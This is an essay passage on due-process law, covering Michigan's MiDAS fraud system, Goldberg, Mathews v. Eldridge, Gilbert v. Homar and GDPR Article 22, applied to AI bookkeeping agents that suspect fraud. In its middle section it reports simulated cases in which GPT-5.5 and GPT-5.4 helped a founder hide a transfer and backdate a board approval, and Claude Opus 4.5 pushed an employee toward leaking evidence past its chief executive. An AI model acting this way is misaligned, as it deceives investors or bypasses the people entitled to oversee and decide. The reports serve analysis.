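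Cahoo, Davison, Cole and two others sued for damages in federal court. The district judge found strong evidence that the procedures had "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements". But he would not let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, because some people had received no notice, some had received a confusing one, and some had ignored theirs.

In 2023 an appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the suit because no earlier case had clearly made the questionnaires and notices unlawful. The opinion, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, did not decide whether they were constitutional. The agency had taken money from these claimants months or years after the notices, and several levels of appeal were available in the meantime.

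Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state if it violated their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. That October, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

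Michigan's $20 million unemployment fraud settlement covered only people who had paid or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). About 3,000 people shared the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

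### Which step failed

Almost every step of Michigan's procedure had a fault, but the worst was the rule that silence proved fraud. Under this rule, people were found to have committed fraud because a letter never reached them. Unclear or undelivered letters would have done much less damage if the agency had still had to prove its case some other way.

Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely than innocent people to stay silent. Suppose a system flags 100 people, 20 of whom committed fraud, and half of each group don't reply because they never see the question. The 50 who don't reply include 10 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, so the share who are guilty is still 20%, the same as before anyone was asked. MiDAS would have ruled against all 50.

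An AI agent should therefore check whether its question arrived before it draws any conclusion from silence. American courts expect a public authority to give notice the way someone who really wanted to inform the person would, and to take further reasonable steps if it learns that the first attempt failed. If its email bounces, the agent can send a text message or raise the matter when the owner next opens the accounting program. Even if the owner has clearly seen the question and ignored it, the agent should take only the steps that its other evidence justifies.

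How long the owner needs depends on what they have to find. Forwarding an email takes a minute, but the only copy of a contract may be in a filing cabinet at an office that is closed until Monday. The owner may also need help from the accountant, so the message should make sense to someone who has never used the agent. It should also name a person the owner can contact, if there is one, because the agent may have misunderstood something that more messages to it won't clear up.

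The agent can also help the owner answer. If the owner says, "That's Dana, who did our brochures," the agent can search the mailbox for Dana's name before asking for more proof.

### Forced answers and false answers

A reply can harm the person who gives it. In the early 1960s, New Jersey investigated police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. Investigators told each officer that prosecutors might use his answers, that he could refuse to incriminate himself, and that he could lose his job if he refused. The officers answered, and prosecutors used some of the answers to convict them.

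In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions of police officers who had to choose between losing their jobs and incriminating themselves. The Court held that the officers had no free choice, so the state could not use their answers in a criminal case. Public employers can still require employees to answer questions about their work, as long as they don't make them give up this protection.

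In *LaChance v. Erickson* (1998), federal agencies had punished employees both for misconduct and for falsely denying it when asked. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this because the right to be heard does not include a right to lie. An employee can stay silent if an honest answer might lead to prosecution, but the Court suggested that the agency may consider that silence when it judges the charge. That is more reasonable than what MiDAS did, because an employee who refuses to answer an investigator has heard the question.

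*Garrity* limits what a government can do, so it would not protect a business owner who answers an AI agent for fear of being locked out. Suppose the owner admits that the invoices were false and the money was their own pay. That may settle the agent's question, but the admission is now in the accounts mailbox, where the outside accountant or a future buyer of the business could read it. The company that runs the agent may keep its own copy, and a tax inspector or a court may be able to demand the admission. In the Florida case described earlier, Anthropic's staff read what a user had typed to Claude before the company contacted law enforcement.

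An employee who answers an agent their employer has deployed is in much the same position as one who answers the employer. So the agent should tell the employee who, as far as it knows, may be able to see the reply, and that they can get advice before answering. It shouldn't promise to keep the answer secret, because it doesn't control the records.

A lie can reasonably make the agent more suspicious, but the agent should first check that the statement was a lie. An owner who says the payments began in March, when they began in January, may have misremembered.

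### Taking the answer seriously

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, whose name is on the Michigan case, that he owed $19,910. He did everything the procedure required and protested online before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. His protest had no effect until September, nine months after the notice, when the agency considered his information, decided that he had been entitled to the benefits and had hidden nothing, and returned the money.

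An agent can also make the opposite mistake of believing whatever it hears. In the simulated fraud described in the previous section, the founder, Marcus, asked GPT-5.5 to remove the $35,000 transfer to himself from a spreadsheet. He said the line came from an old planning exercise and was confusing. GPT-5.5 replaced it with a general reserve for closing costs. It had already seen a lawyer's instruction not to send investors a figure without her approval, and an investor's question about why the total looked low. In another run, reported by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at first refused to help but gave in when Marcus said the problem had been resolved. It then drafted a backdated board approval of the payment. Either model could have asked for a bank statement before working on the records.

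The same researchers' simulated AI company, also from the previous section, is a harder case, in which the person in charge answers the agent but explains little. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, learned that the company was about to announce that its new model had withstood 150 examples designed to break its safeguards. An older folder suggested that the model had failed at 15.

Atlas took this to the chief executive. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) reports that this character was a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The character replied that he had looked at the evidence and "decided to proceed".

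After the head of evaluations resigned and the folder disappeared, Atlas gave the junior employee, Jenny, evidence and a draft post. It also told her that researchers at other companies were praising the result, and suggested that her question would "fit naturally" into their discussion. But it repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act.

The chief executive's answer was weak because he said he was confident in the result but didn't explain why the older test didn't matter. Atlas could have asked him why, but instead it said it accepted his decision, which gave him no reason to explain further. The resignation and the missing folder then raised a new suspicion, that someone was hiding evidence. His earlier reply could not have addressed this, since neither event had happened yet. Atlas should have put the new suspicion to him, or to someone else with authority over the project, before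 it tried to send anything outside the company. If he had then refused to say where the folder was, Atlas would have had better grounds for concern, but still no permission to disclose the files.

The case is a single transcript, and Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that people can set up a scenario to get a particular outcome. Lynch told the Bureau that the case raised the question of who is accountable, since nobody had instructed Atlas to leak anything or to coach Jenny.

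### Working at night, and answering to other software

An AI agent can finish a quarter's accounts at two in the morning and immediately have a question for the owner. If it checks every minute until eight and finds no reply, the owner is most likely asleep. The deadline for a reply should therefore run from when the owner could reasonably be expected to see the message. The agent may also stop running before the reply arrives, so it needs to save the question and the evidence where its next session, or a person, will find them.

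Speed also makes it easy to ask too many questions. If the agent sends 20 queries a night about missing receipts, the owner may start deleting them unread, as Cahoo did with her emails. A suspicion of fraud should go in a separate message with a clear subject line, and the queries about receipts can go in a weekly list.

Sometimes the agent takes its instructions from another program. Suppose the owner runs the office with a general assistant, which gives the accounts to the bookkeeping agent. When the bookkeeping agent asks about the supplier, the assistant may reply within two seconds that the payments are for approved design work. That reply may be based on the contract, or it may be a plausible guess that a language model generated to complete the task.

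The bookkeeping agent should ask the assistant what its answer is based on and look at the document itself. A good document may settle the matter. But telling the assistant about a suspicion does not tell the owner, who could lose the payment system or face an inspection. If the suspicion remains, the bookkeeping agent should ask the assistant to pass the message to the owner unchanged, and should not treat the assistant's answer or silence as the owner's.

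## Hearing before or after acting: weighing the costs

Asking the owner about a suspicious payment takes time, and a dishonest owner could use that time to move money or delete records. An agent could avoid this by acting first and listening afterwards. American courts have long had to decide when officials may act before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court usually weighs the harm an earlier hearing would prevent against the burden it would impose.

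### Welfare and disability benefits

After welfare recipients sued New York City in the late 1960s, the city adopted a fairly careful procedure for stopping payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If the caseworker still wanted to stop the payments and a supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter giving its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person or question witnesses. They could do both at a hearing after the payments had stopped, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

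Justice Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), held that welfare recipients had to be able to state their case in person and cross-examine the witnesses against them before the city stopped their payments. If the city was wrong, it might take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits", and somebody who has to spend the day finding food is badly placed to fight a welfare office. Many recipients also could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and the outcome often depended on whether the official believed them.

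The city argued that it saved money by stopping payments promptly, especially as most people accepted the decision without a challenge. Brennan agreed that earlier hearings would cost more, and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings. But he reasoned that the city could keep the cost down by holding hearings quickly, and that it had its own interest in not cutting off people who qualified. Justice Black, dissenting, argued that the extra procedure would be a heavy burden because more than nine million people received such aid and the lists changed constantly.

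Six years later the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him explaining why it thought he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency ended his benefits anyway. He could have asked for a reconsideration and then an oral hearing, but he sued, arguing that *Goldberg* gave him a right to the hearing first.

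Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), rejected the claim that Eldridge was entitled to an oral hearing before his disability benefits stopped. The benefits did not depend on need, so a disabled worker might have savings or a working spouse, and could apply for welfare if not. Medical reports settled most cases, and doctors can put their findings in writing. Some cases also required an official to judge whether somebody was telling the truth, but Powell said that the rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." The agency had also given Eldridge a summary of its evidence and a chance to answer it in writing. The Court held that this exchange was enough before the benefits stopped, provided that an oral hearing was available afterwards.

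The weak point in this reasoning was the delay between losing benefits and getting a decision after an oral hearing, which was more than a year. Powell accepted that the hardship could be significant, but thought that other income and public assistance would usually make it less severe than a welfare recipient's. Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative and noted that the Eldridges had reportedly lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

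It was also hard to tell how often the agency made mistakes. The two sides offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions. Neither is the true error rate, because the lower figure leaves out people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed, and the higher one includes people who won with new medical evidence that the agency had not seen.

### The three factors as a formula

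Powell told courts to consider the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Put as a formula, the test is to add a safeguard when

(P₀ − P₁) × H > C

Here P₀ is the chance of a wrong decision without the safeguard, P₁ is the chance with it, H is the harm from a wrong decision, and C is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose one decision in ten is wrong, a hearing would reduce that to one in twenty-five, and a wrong decision does $500 of harm. The hearing then prevents an average of $30 of harm per case, so it is worth holding only if it costs less than that.

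Powell did not write this formula, and he said that financial cost alone should not control the result. He did say that a safeguard's benefit "may be outweighed by the cost", and that spending on hearings for the undeserving may leave less money for the deserving. A headnote (an editor's summary) to the Court's 1990 decision in *Zinermon v. Burch* refers to the "Mathews equation" in discussing the unusual case in which a state employee does something random and unauthorized. A prior hearing would have had almost no value as a safeguard in that case, because nobody could have arranged one. A company that has already seen its AI agents lock people out in tests would struggle to argue that it could not have arranged a hearing.

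If the choice is between a hearing now and a hearing later, H covers only the harm that the later hearing can't repair. Powell reasoned this way about Eldridge, who would get all his money back if he won and so stood to lose only the use of it while he waited. For a welfare recipient, that loss could mean going hungry. A later hearing repairs very little of the damage from a mistaken email to the police, so almost all of the harm counts in favor of asking first.

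P₁ depends on how a procedure works in practice. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses *Holmes v. Knodell*, a case about food benefits in which people faced long telephone waits and often could not reach a live representative. They had a formal right to be heard, but a right that people can't use doesn't lower the error rate. Neither does an agent's question if it goes to a mailbox nobody reads.

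Protecting someone's right to be heard can harm outsiders. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The publisher of an assessment test could lose business if people saw the test. The court held that the risk of wrongly taking away someone's benefits mattered more, and let people use the relevant parts of the test in their appeals under a protective order, which restricted how they could use the material. The order gave them most of the value of that right while reducing the harm to the publisher.

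The answer can also change when the facts do. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that more welfare recipients have had jobs since a 1996 reform, so some must miss work to attend a hearing. It also notes that agencies now use automated decisions that are difficult to challenge. Both changes may call for weighing the factors again. AI could make some safeguards less burdensome. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says AI could help agencies explain decisions to each person individually, which would help people spot mistakes and focus their appeals. If a safeguard adds almost no burden, even a small fall in errors justifies it. A bookkeeping agent can write a clear question in seconds, so the burden of asking is mostly the owner's time.

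### Suspending first and listening soon after

In August 1992, Pennsylvania state police arrested Richard Homar in a drug raid and charged him with offences including a felony. Homar was a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, which suspended him without pay from the day of his arrest. The charges were dismissed on 1 September, but the university did not hear his side until 18 September. Even then it did not tell him that the police had reported a confession, so he could not respond to the report before the university demoted him to groundskeeper.

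In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), all nine US Supreme Court justices agreed that a university could suspend Homar, one of its police officers, before hearing him. A short suspension harms an employee much less than dismissal does, and the university had a strong interest in quickly taking an officer charged with a felony off duty. The most important factor was the risk of error, which was low because an independent body had already found reason to arrest and charge him. An early hearing is meant to check that there are reasonable grounds for the step, and the arrest and charge already provided that assurance.

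The justices also distinguished suspension from the dismissals in *Loudermill* because a suspended employee can still ask for a milder outcome later. A short delay may even help the employee, since officials who must decide at once could leave the suspension in place out of caution.

Acting before a hearing works only if the hearing follows quickly. In *Gilbert v. Homar*, Justice Scalia wrote that the risk of error "increased substantially" once the charges were dropped. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the university had then waited too long to hold a hearing.

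An AI agent can borrow only part of this reasoning. Holding back a payment for two days is temporary, like the suspension. But nobody independent has reviewed the agent's suspicion, so the agent is more like a university that suspends an officer because a colleague thinks he looks guilty. The agent should therefore provide a hearing much sooner than seventeen days after acting, and it can usually ask its question in the same message that announces the hold.

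The law also allows action before a hearing in an emergency, or where notice would defeat the purpose, as when a warned person could hide money that a court is about to freeze. In *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009), Lord Hoffmann wrote that "any notice is better than none" and expected cases with no time for notice to be rare, because there is usually time for at least a telephone call.

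### Reporting, asking or doing nothing

The formula compares a procedure with and without a safeguard, but an agent can also do nothing about a suspicion. Asking can itself cause errors, because it warns guilty people. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose bookkeeping agents at many small firms flag 1,000 owners for possible fraud, and 50 of them are guilty. Reporting an honest owner does 20 units of harm, leaving a fraud unreported does 100, and asking a question does 0.5. Asking clears 90% of the honest owners but also 10% of the guilty ones. The agents then report everyone they have not cleared, but by then a share *t* of the remaining guilty owners has escaped because the question warned them.

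- If the agents report everyone at once, they report 950 honest owners, at a cost of 950 × 20 = 19,000.
- If they do nothing, they miss 50 frauds, at a cost of 50 × 100 = 5,000.
- If they ask first, the questions cost 500, the 95 honest owners who fail to clear themselves cost 1,900, and the five guilty owners who talk their way out cost 500. That makes 2,900. Of the other 45 guilty owners, the share *t* escapes, which adds 4,500*t*.

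Asking first beats reporting at once for any value of *t*, because the total is only 7,400 even if every warned fraudster escapes. But reporting at once is a poor baseline, because nineteen out of twenty reports would be wrong on evidence this weak. The agents would do better to stay silent than to report at once, and asking beats silence only when *t* is below about 47%.

Now suppose the evidence is much stronger, and 600 of the 1,000 flagged owners are guilty. Doing nothing would cost 60,000. Reporting everyone at once would cost 8,000, because only 400 owners are honest. Asking first would cost 7,300 + 54,000*t*. Asking first therefore costs less than reporting everyone only if *t* is below about 1.3%, or about seven of the 540 guilty owners whom the agents would otherwise have reported. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of guilty owners.

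| Guilty owners among 1,000 flagged | Report at once | Do nothing | Ask first, if nobody escapes | Asking is cheapest while *t* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19,600 | 2,000 | 2,660 | Never cheapest |
| 50 | 19,000 | 5,000 | 2,900 | 47% |
| 300 | 14,000 | 30,000 | 4,900 | 34% |
| 600 | 8,000 | 60,000 | 7,300 | 1.3% |
| 700 | 6,000 | 70,000 | 8,100 | Never cheapest |

With these costs, reporting is better than doing nothing only if more than one in six of the flagged owners is guilty. Below that level, asking the owner first is justified only if it is better than doing nothing. With only 20 guilty owners in 1,000 it isn't, because the agents would trouble 980 honest people and still report 98 of them. Above that level, the alternative to asking is an immediate report, and a hearing prevents fewer mistakes as the evidence gets stronger. Near the bottom of the table, the gain in accuracy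 alone may not justify a hearing.

An agent does not know which row its case belongs in. The round-number monthly payments to a supplier that isn't in the register could fit any of them, and a language model's confidence is a poor guide. The company that runs the agents could find out by checking a sample of their past suspicions and counting how many were right. This is also closer to what Powell intended, since he was choosing a rule for a whole class of cases.

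The results also depend heavily on how well asking works, and real figures are scarce. Resnik, in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, reports that Oregon's prisons held more than 10,000 disciplinary hearings in 2018, and that hearing officers dismissed about 13% of the cases. Nobody knows how many of the prisoners were innocent, so we can't tell what share of them the officers cleared, but the dismissal rate suggests that 90% may be too high. With 50 guilty owners, asking has to clear at least 79% of honest owners to beat doing nothing, even if no guilty owner escapes.

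If asking cleared only half of the honest owners, the agents would be left with 475 honest owners and 45 guilty ones. Asking and then reporting everyone who remained would cost 10,500, twice as much as silence, and fewer than one in ten reports would be right, so the agents should drop the matter.

The value of *t* depends on what a warned person can do. American law on forfeiture, in which the government takes property connected with a crime, distinguishes land from cars on a similar basis. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the government must ordinarily hold a hearing before it seizes land, because nobody can move or hide it. The government may seize a car before a hearing if the owner could otherwise hide or destroy it.

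In the bookkeeping example, the bank has its own record of every payment, which the owner can't delete. The owner could delete the invoices, but the agent can make sure the firm's backup holds a copy before it asks. The money is harder to protect, because the owner could send it abroad in an afternoon. So *t* is probably low for payments the firm made long ago and higher when a large balance is still in the account. The calculation also counts it as an escape when the owner gets scared and stops the false payments, although the firm and its investors lose nothing further. This makes asking look worse than it is.

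### Whether the sums leave out respect

Suppose that 2% of the guilty owners in the stronger case would escape. The total loss is then 8,380 units if the agent asks first and 8,000 if it reports at once, so the loss is smaller if it reports all 1,000 owners without asking any of them. Among them are 400 honest owners who first hear of the accusation from an inspector. The calculation assigns a loss of 20 units to each of these 400, the same as if the agent had listened to them carefully and got it wrong, so it doesn't account for the fact that nobody asked them.

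Soon after *Mathews*, Mashaw complained in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the question of value. He thought it should have considered the different theories of what due process is for.

A defender of the formula can answer that the agent could count disrespect too, but nobody can say how much weight it should get. If the agent adds five units for every person reported without a hearing, guilty or not, the total for reporting at once rises from 8,000 to 13,000. Asking first then has the lower total until about 11% of the guilty owners escape. But five is no easier to justify than one or fifty, so anyone can choose the number that produces the answer they already wanted. And a person who thinks, with Lord Reed in *Osborn*, that a hearing is owed will not agree that adding a number to the total,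 however large, removes the duty to give one.

A better reply is to guarantee some minimum out of respect, such as a clear question and time to answer it, and to weigh costs when deciding whether the owner should also get an interview, an accountant's opinion or a second round of replies. Respect is a good reason for the minimum, but it doesn't settle those further choices. *Mathews* fits this reading. Powell quoted an earlier judge's view that the essence of due process is notice of the case and an "opportunity to meet it", and Eldridge had received both before his benefits stopped. The Court weighed costs to decide whether he should have had more.

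On this view, the agent should ask before it reports, even in the stronger case, unless it has a specific reason to think this owner would use the warning to hide something. That policy will sometimes let a guilty person go. In the example, it adds a loss of 380 units out of about 8,000, a difference well within the margin of error because the numbers are invented.

Judges also disagree about how far the *Mathews* test reaches. In a separate opinion in *Culley*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that it applies when the government withholds benefits such as welfare, but not when it takes private property. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Forfeiture Case Has Seed for Due Process Test's Demise* (2024) suggested that his opinion might start a larger change in the law. Only Justice Thomas joined the opinion, and the test remains the usual starting point for now.

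### Pausing a payment

An agent can take a temporary step while it asks for an explanation, as the university did when it suspended Homar, so it does not have to choose between only asking and making a report it cannot undo. If the agent holds Friday's payment and tells the owner why, the owner can clear the matter up on Thursday and the supplier still gets paid on time.

A pause is useful when it causes little inconvenience and prevents something that a warning would otherwise set off. In the case with 50 guilty owners, if half of those who remain after questioning would escape when the agents only ask, the total cost of asking is 5,150, slightly more than that of doing nothing. If pausing the payment reduces the share who escape to 10% and causes each of the 1,000 owners one unit of inconvenience, the total falls to 4,350 and asking is worthwhile again. But if the inconvenience is two units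 each, the total is 5,350 and the agents should do nothing.

Lord Hoffmann's Jamaican case shows that a pause isn't neutral. Newspapers had reported allegations that a bank's customer was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. The bank gave 32 days' notice that it would close the customer's accounts, and later allowed another month. Three days before the new date, the customer applied to a judge without telling the bank and obtained an order that the bank keep the accounts open. By preserving the existing position, the order forced the bank to go on serving a customer it distrusted and to risk its reputation. Lord Hoffmann observed that nobody can "stop the world" until a trial, and said that a court choosing a temporary measure should take the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice" to one side or the other.

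The bookkeeping agent should therefore consider who is waiting for the money. A large supplier can usually wait two days for a monthly fee, but a self-employed designer may need it for rent. Delaying an employee's wages raises the same problem as stopping the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, because the person goes without money while others establish the facts. If the suspicious payment is a deposit that secures a contract by noon, a pause may lose the contract permanently, so the agent should try to phone the owner before the deadline.

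A pause can also last too long. Halima Culley, after whom the forfeiture case is named, had bought a car for her son to use at university in Alabama. Police stopped him, found marijuana, and took the car. She eventually got it back because she hadn't known about the drugs, but it took 20 months. The majority held that the Constitution required a timely forfeiture hearing, but not a separate, earlier hearing on whether the state could keep the car in the meantime. It noted that she had waited six months to answer the state's claim and another year to raise her defence. Gorsuch was more troubled by the delay. He wrote that some police forces depend on money from forfeitures, and that even innocent owners sometimes pay a fee to get their property back sooner.

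An AI agent has no budget to fill, but it also loses nothing by pausing, and it may move on to other work and forget that somebody is waiting. So it should set an end date at the start of every pause and tell the owner about the pause at once. Mei and Broyde (2025, *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*) complain that people subject to algorithmic decisions in the United States often have rights that begin "only after the harm occurs". An owner who learns of a pause from an angry supplier would have the same complaint.

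The pause should cover only the payment in doubt, and the owner should be able to make that payment without the agent, since otherwise the pause amounts to a lockout. A guilty owner can therefore still send the money, leaving the agent with only a note in the books and a record that it asked. In a larger firm, where the agent suspects an employee, the employer can arrange for a manager to release the payment instead, so that the employee cannot bypass the pause.

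If the end date arrives without an answer, the agent should review what it knows and check whether the owner saw the message. It should not extend the pause just because the question is still open. If the reason for the pause no longer applies before the end date, the pause should end then, as Homar's suspension perhaps should have ended when the charges against him were dismissed. For example, if the owner sends a cleaner scan on Wednesday and the supplier's correct name turns out to be in the register, the agent can schedule Friday's payment right away.

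## Human review and the right to contest automated decisions

When the owner answers the bookkeeping agent's question about the supplier, the agent must decide whether the answer is good enough. The agent has already formed the suspicion, gathered the evidence and written the accusation, so it is judging its own work. Courts have long worried about people in that position, and newer laws on automated decisions often give the affected person a review by a human.

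### Accuser, investigator and judge

In 1610, five years before Bagg's case, Chief Justice Coke ruled for Thomas Bonham, a doctor whom the London College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising without its licence. One of his reasons was that the college's officers were both judges and a party to the case, since the college kept half of each fine. English courts now look beyond financial interest and open hostility. Since *Porter v Magill*, a 2001 House of Lords decision, they have asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias.

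American courts are fairly tolerant of officials who investigate a case and then judge it. In 1973 Wisconsin's medical examining board investigated whether Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and split fees. It questioned witnesses in a closed session, where Larkin's lawyer could be present but could not cross-examine them. The board then announced a second hearing, on whether to suspend Larkin's licence. A federal court stopped that hearing because it thought the board could not fairly rule on charges from its own investigation.

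The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Justice White, who later wrote *Loudermill*, began with a "presumption of honesty and integrity" in adjudicators. To overcome it, Larkin would have had to show that the risk of prejudgment was too high given how people actually think. White pointed out that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may also preside at the trial, because finding grounds to bring a case is different from finding it proved.

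He contrasted Larkin's case with one from 1955, in which a state judge had questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. That judge had very likely relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which nobody could cross-examine him about, whereas Larkin's lawyer had heard what the board heard.

*Withrow* sets only a constitutional minimum. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, though the agency's heads may do both. In 1950 the U.S. Supreme Court found that deportation hearings defeated the purpose of that Act, because the same inspector could question the immigrant, present the government's evidence, add a charge and then propose the outcome. After losing in the lower court, even Wisconsin's board began to assign each investigation to one member and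 keep the others away from it.

The minimum may also be rising. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) raises a substantial question about part of *Withrow*. In *Williams*, Pennsylvania's chief justice had sat in a death-row prisoner's case even though, as district attorney decades earlier, he had personally approved seeking the death penalty. The Supreme Court held that due process barred him from sitting, but it did not discuss agencies, so *Withrow* still governs them.

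An AI agent deserves the benefit of the doubt less than Larkin's board did. White's presumption applied to people in public office, and the board had several members who could disagree with each other. The agent is also closer to the secretive judge of 1955 whenever its suspicion depends on something the owner can't examine, such as how it read a blurred scan. Attaching the scan would fix that problem. Having a second copy of the same model check the conclusion may add little, because the copy would probably misread the scan the same way.

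### Article 22 of the GDPR

In Europe, the best-known right to human review of automated decisions comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Much of the article's effect depends on how its four paragraphs work together.

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruiting as examples of similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if a human really takes part in the decision, but having somebody click "approve" isn't enough. European regulators' 2018 guidance requires the reviewer to have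 the authority and competence to change the result.

The second paragraph allows a company to automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The fourth paragraph narrows these exceptions for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

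The right to be heard is in the third paragraph. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When the company relies on a statute instead, that statute must contain the safeguards.

The third paragraph of Article 22 does not specify when the person may speak. Because people can only contest a decision that already exists, a company can reasonably read the whole paragraph as describing what happens afterwards. On that reading, a person could lose an account on Monday and first give their side on Thursday. Article 22 also does not require notice of the grounds. That comes from other articles, which entitle people to see their data and to receive meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

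The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened both sets of rights. Its first major ruling on Article 22, in December 2023, involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighed the applicant's data, which it treated as a trade secret, and said the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

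In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Houston teachers, whose employer couldn't explain their scores, had no such right to an explanation.

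A Dutch case shows what human intervention requires. Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. As Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

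### The proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would change the contract exception. At present, the fact that a human could make a decision equally well may count as evidence that automating it was not "necessary". Under the proposal, the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer be enough to show this.

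Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to the Uber case. The study concluded that Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection, even if staff could have done the work. The institute speaks for workers, and a court might still have rejected the argument. The proposal would mainly affect the stage before a decision. Drivers would lose part of their case for having a human decide, but would keep the third paragraph's right to human intervention afterwards.

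EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first compromise text from the EU's member states, who negotiate in the Council, dropped the change altogether, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again included a passage in its preamble allowing a company to automate a decision that a human could also take. The passage would also have companies choose the least intrusive system when several automated ones work equally well.

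The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the original Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

The Commission also wants to let companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. This part of the package is less noticed but could matter as much to someone contesting a decision. An employer could refuse a suspended worker's request by saying the worker was only gathering evidence for a dispute. The Council's first compromise would have allowed a refusal only if the company could demonstrate an abusive intention, which EDRi thought more precise but still a dangerous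 precedent. Other Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated their work. Without these requests, a worker with a right to contest a decision might have no way to learn what was wrong with it.

### Other laws, and when they let a person speak

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation what part a "high-risk" AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. Article 86 does not require anyone to listen to the person's reply. Its practical value is also uncertain for now because, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, amendments the Council adopted in June 2026 postponed the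 main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, is stricter and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, can discuss it with a contact person, and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules come closer than Article 22 to what the three Uber drivers needed. However, a worker may still lose the account before having a chance to respond, and two weeks without income can be hard for a driver with a car loan.

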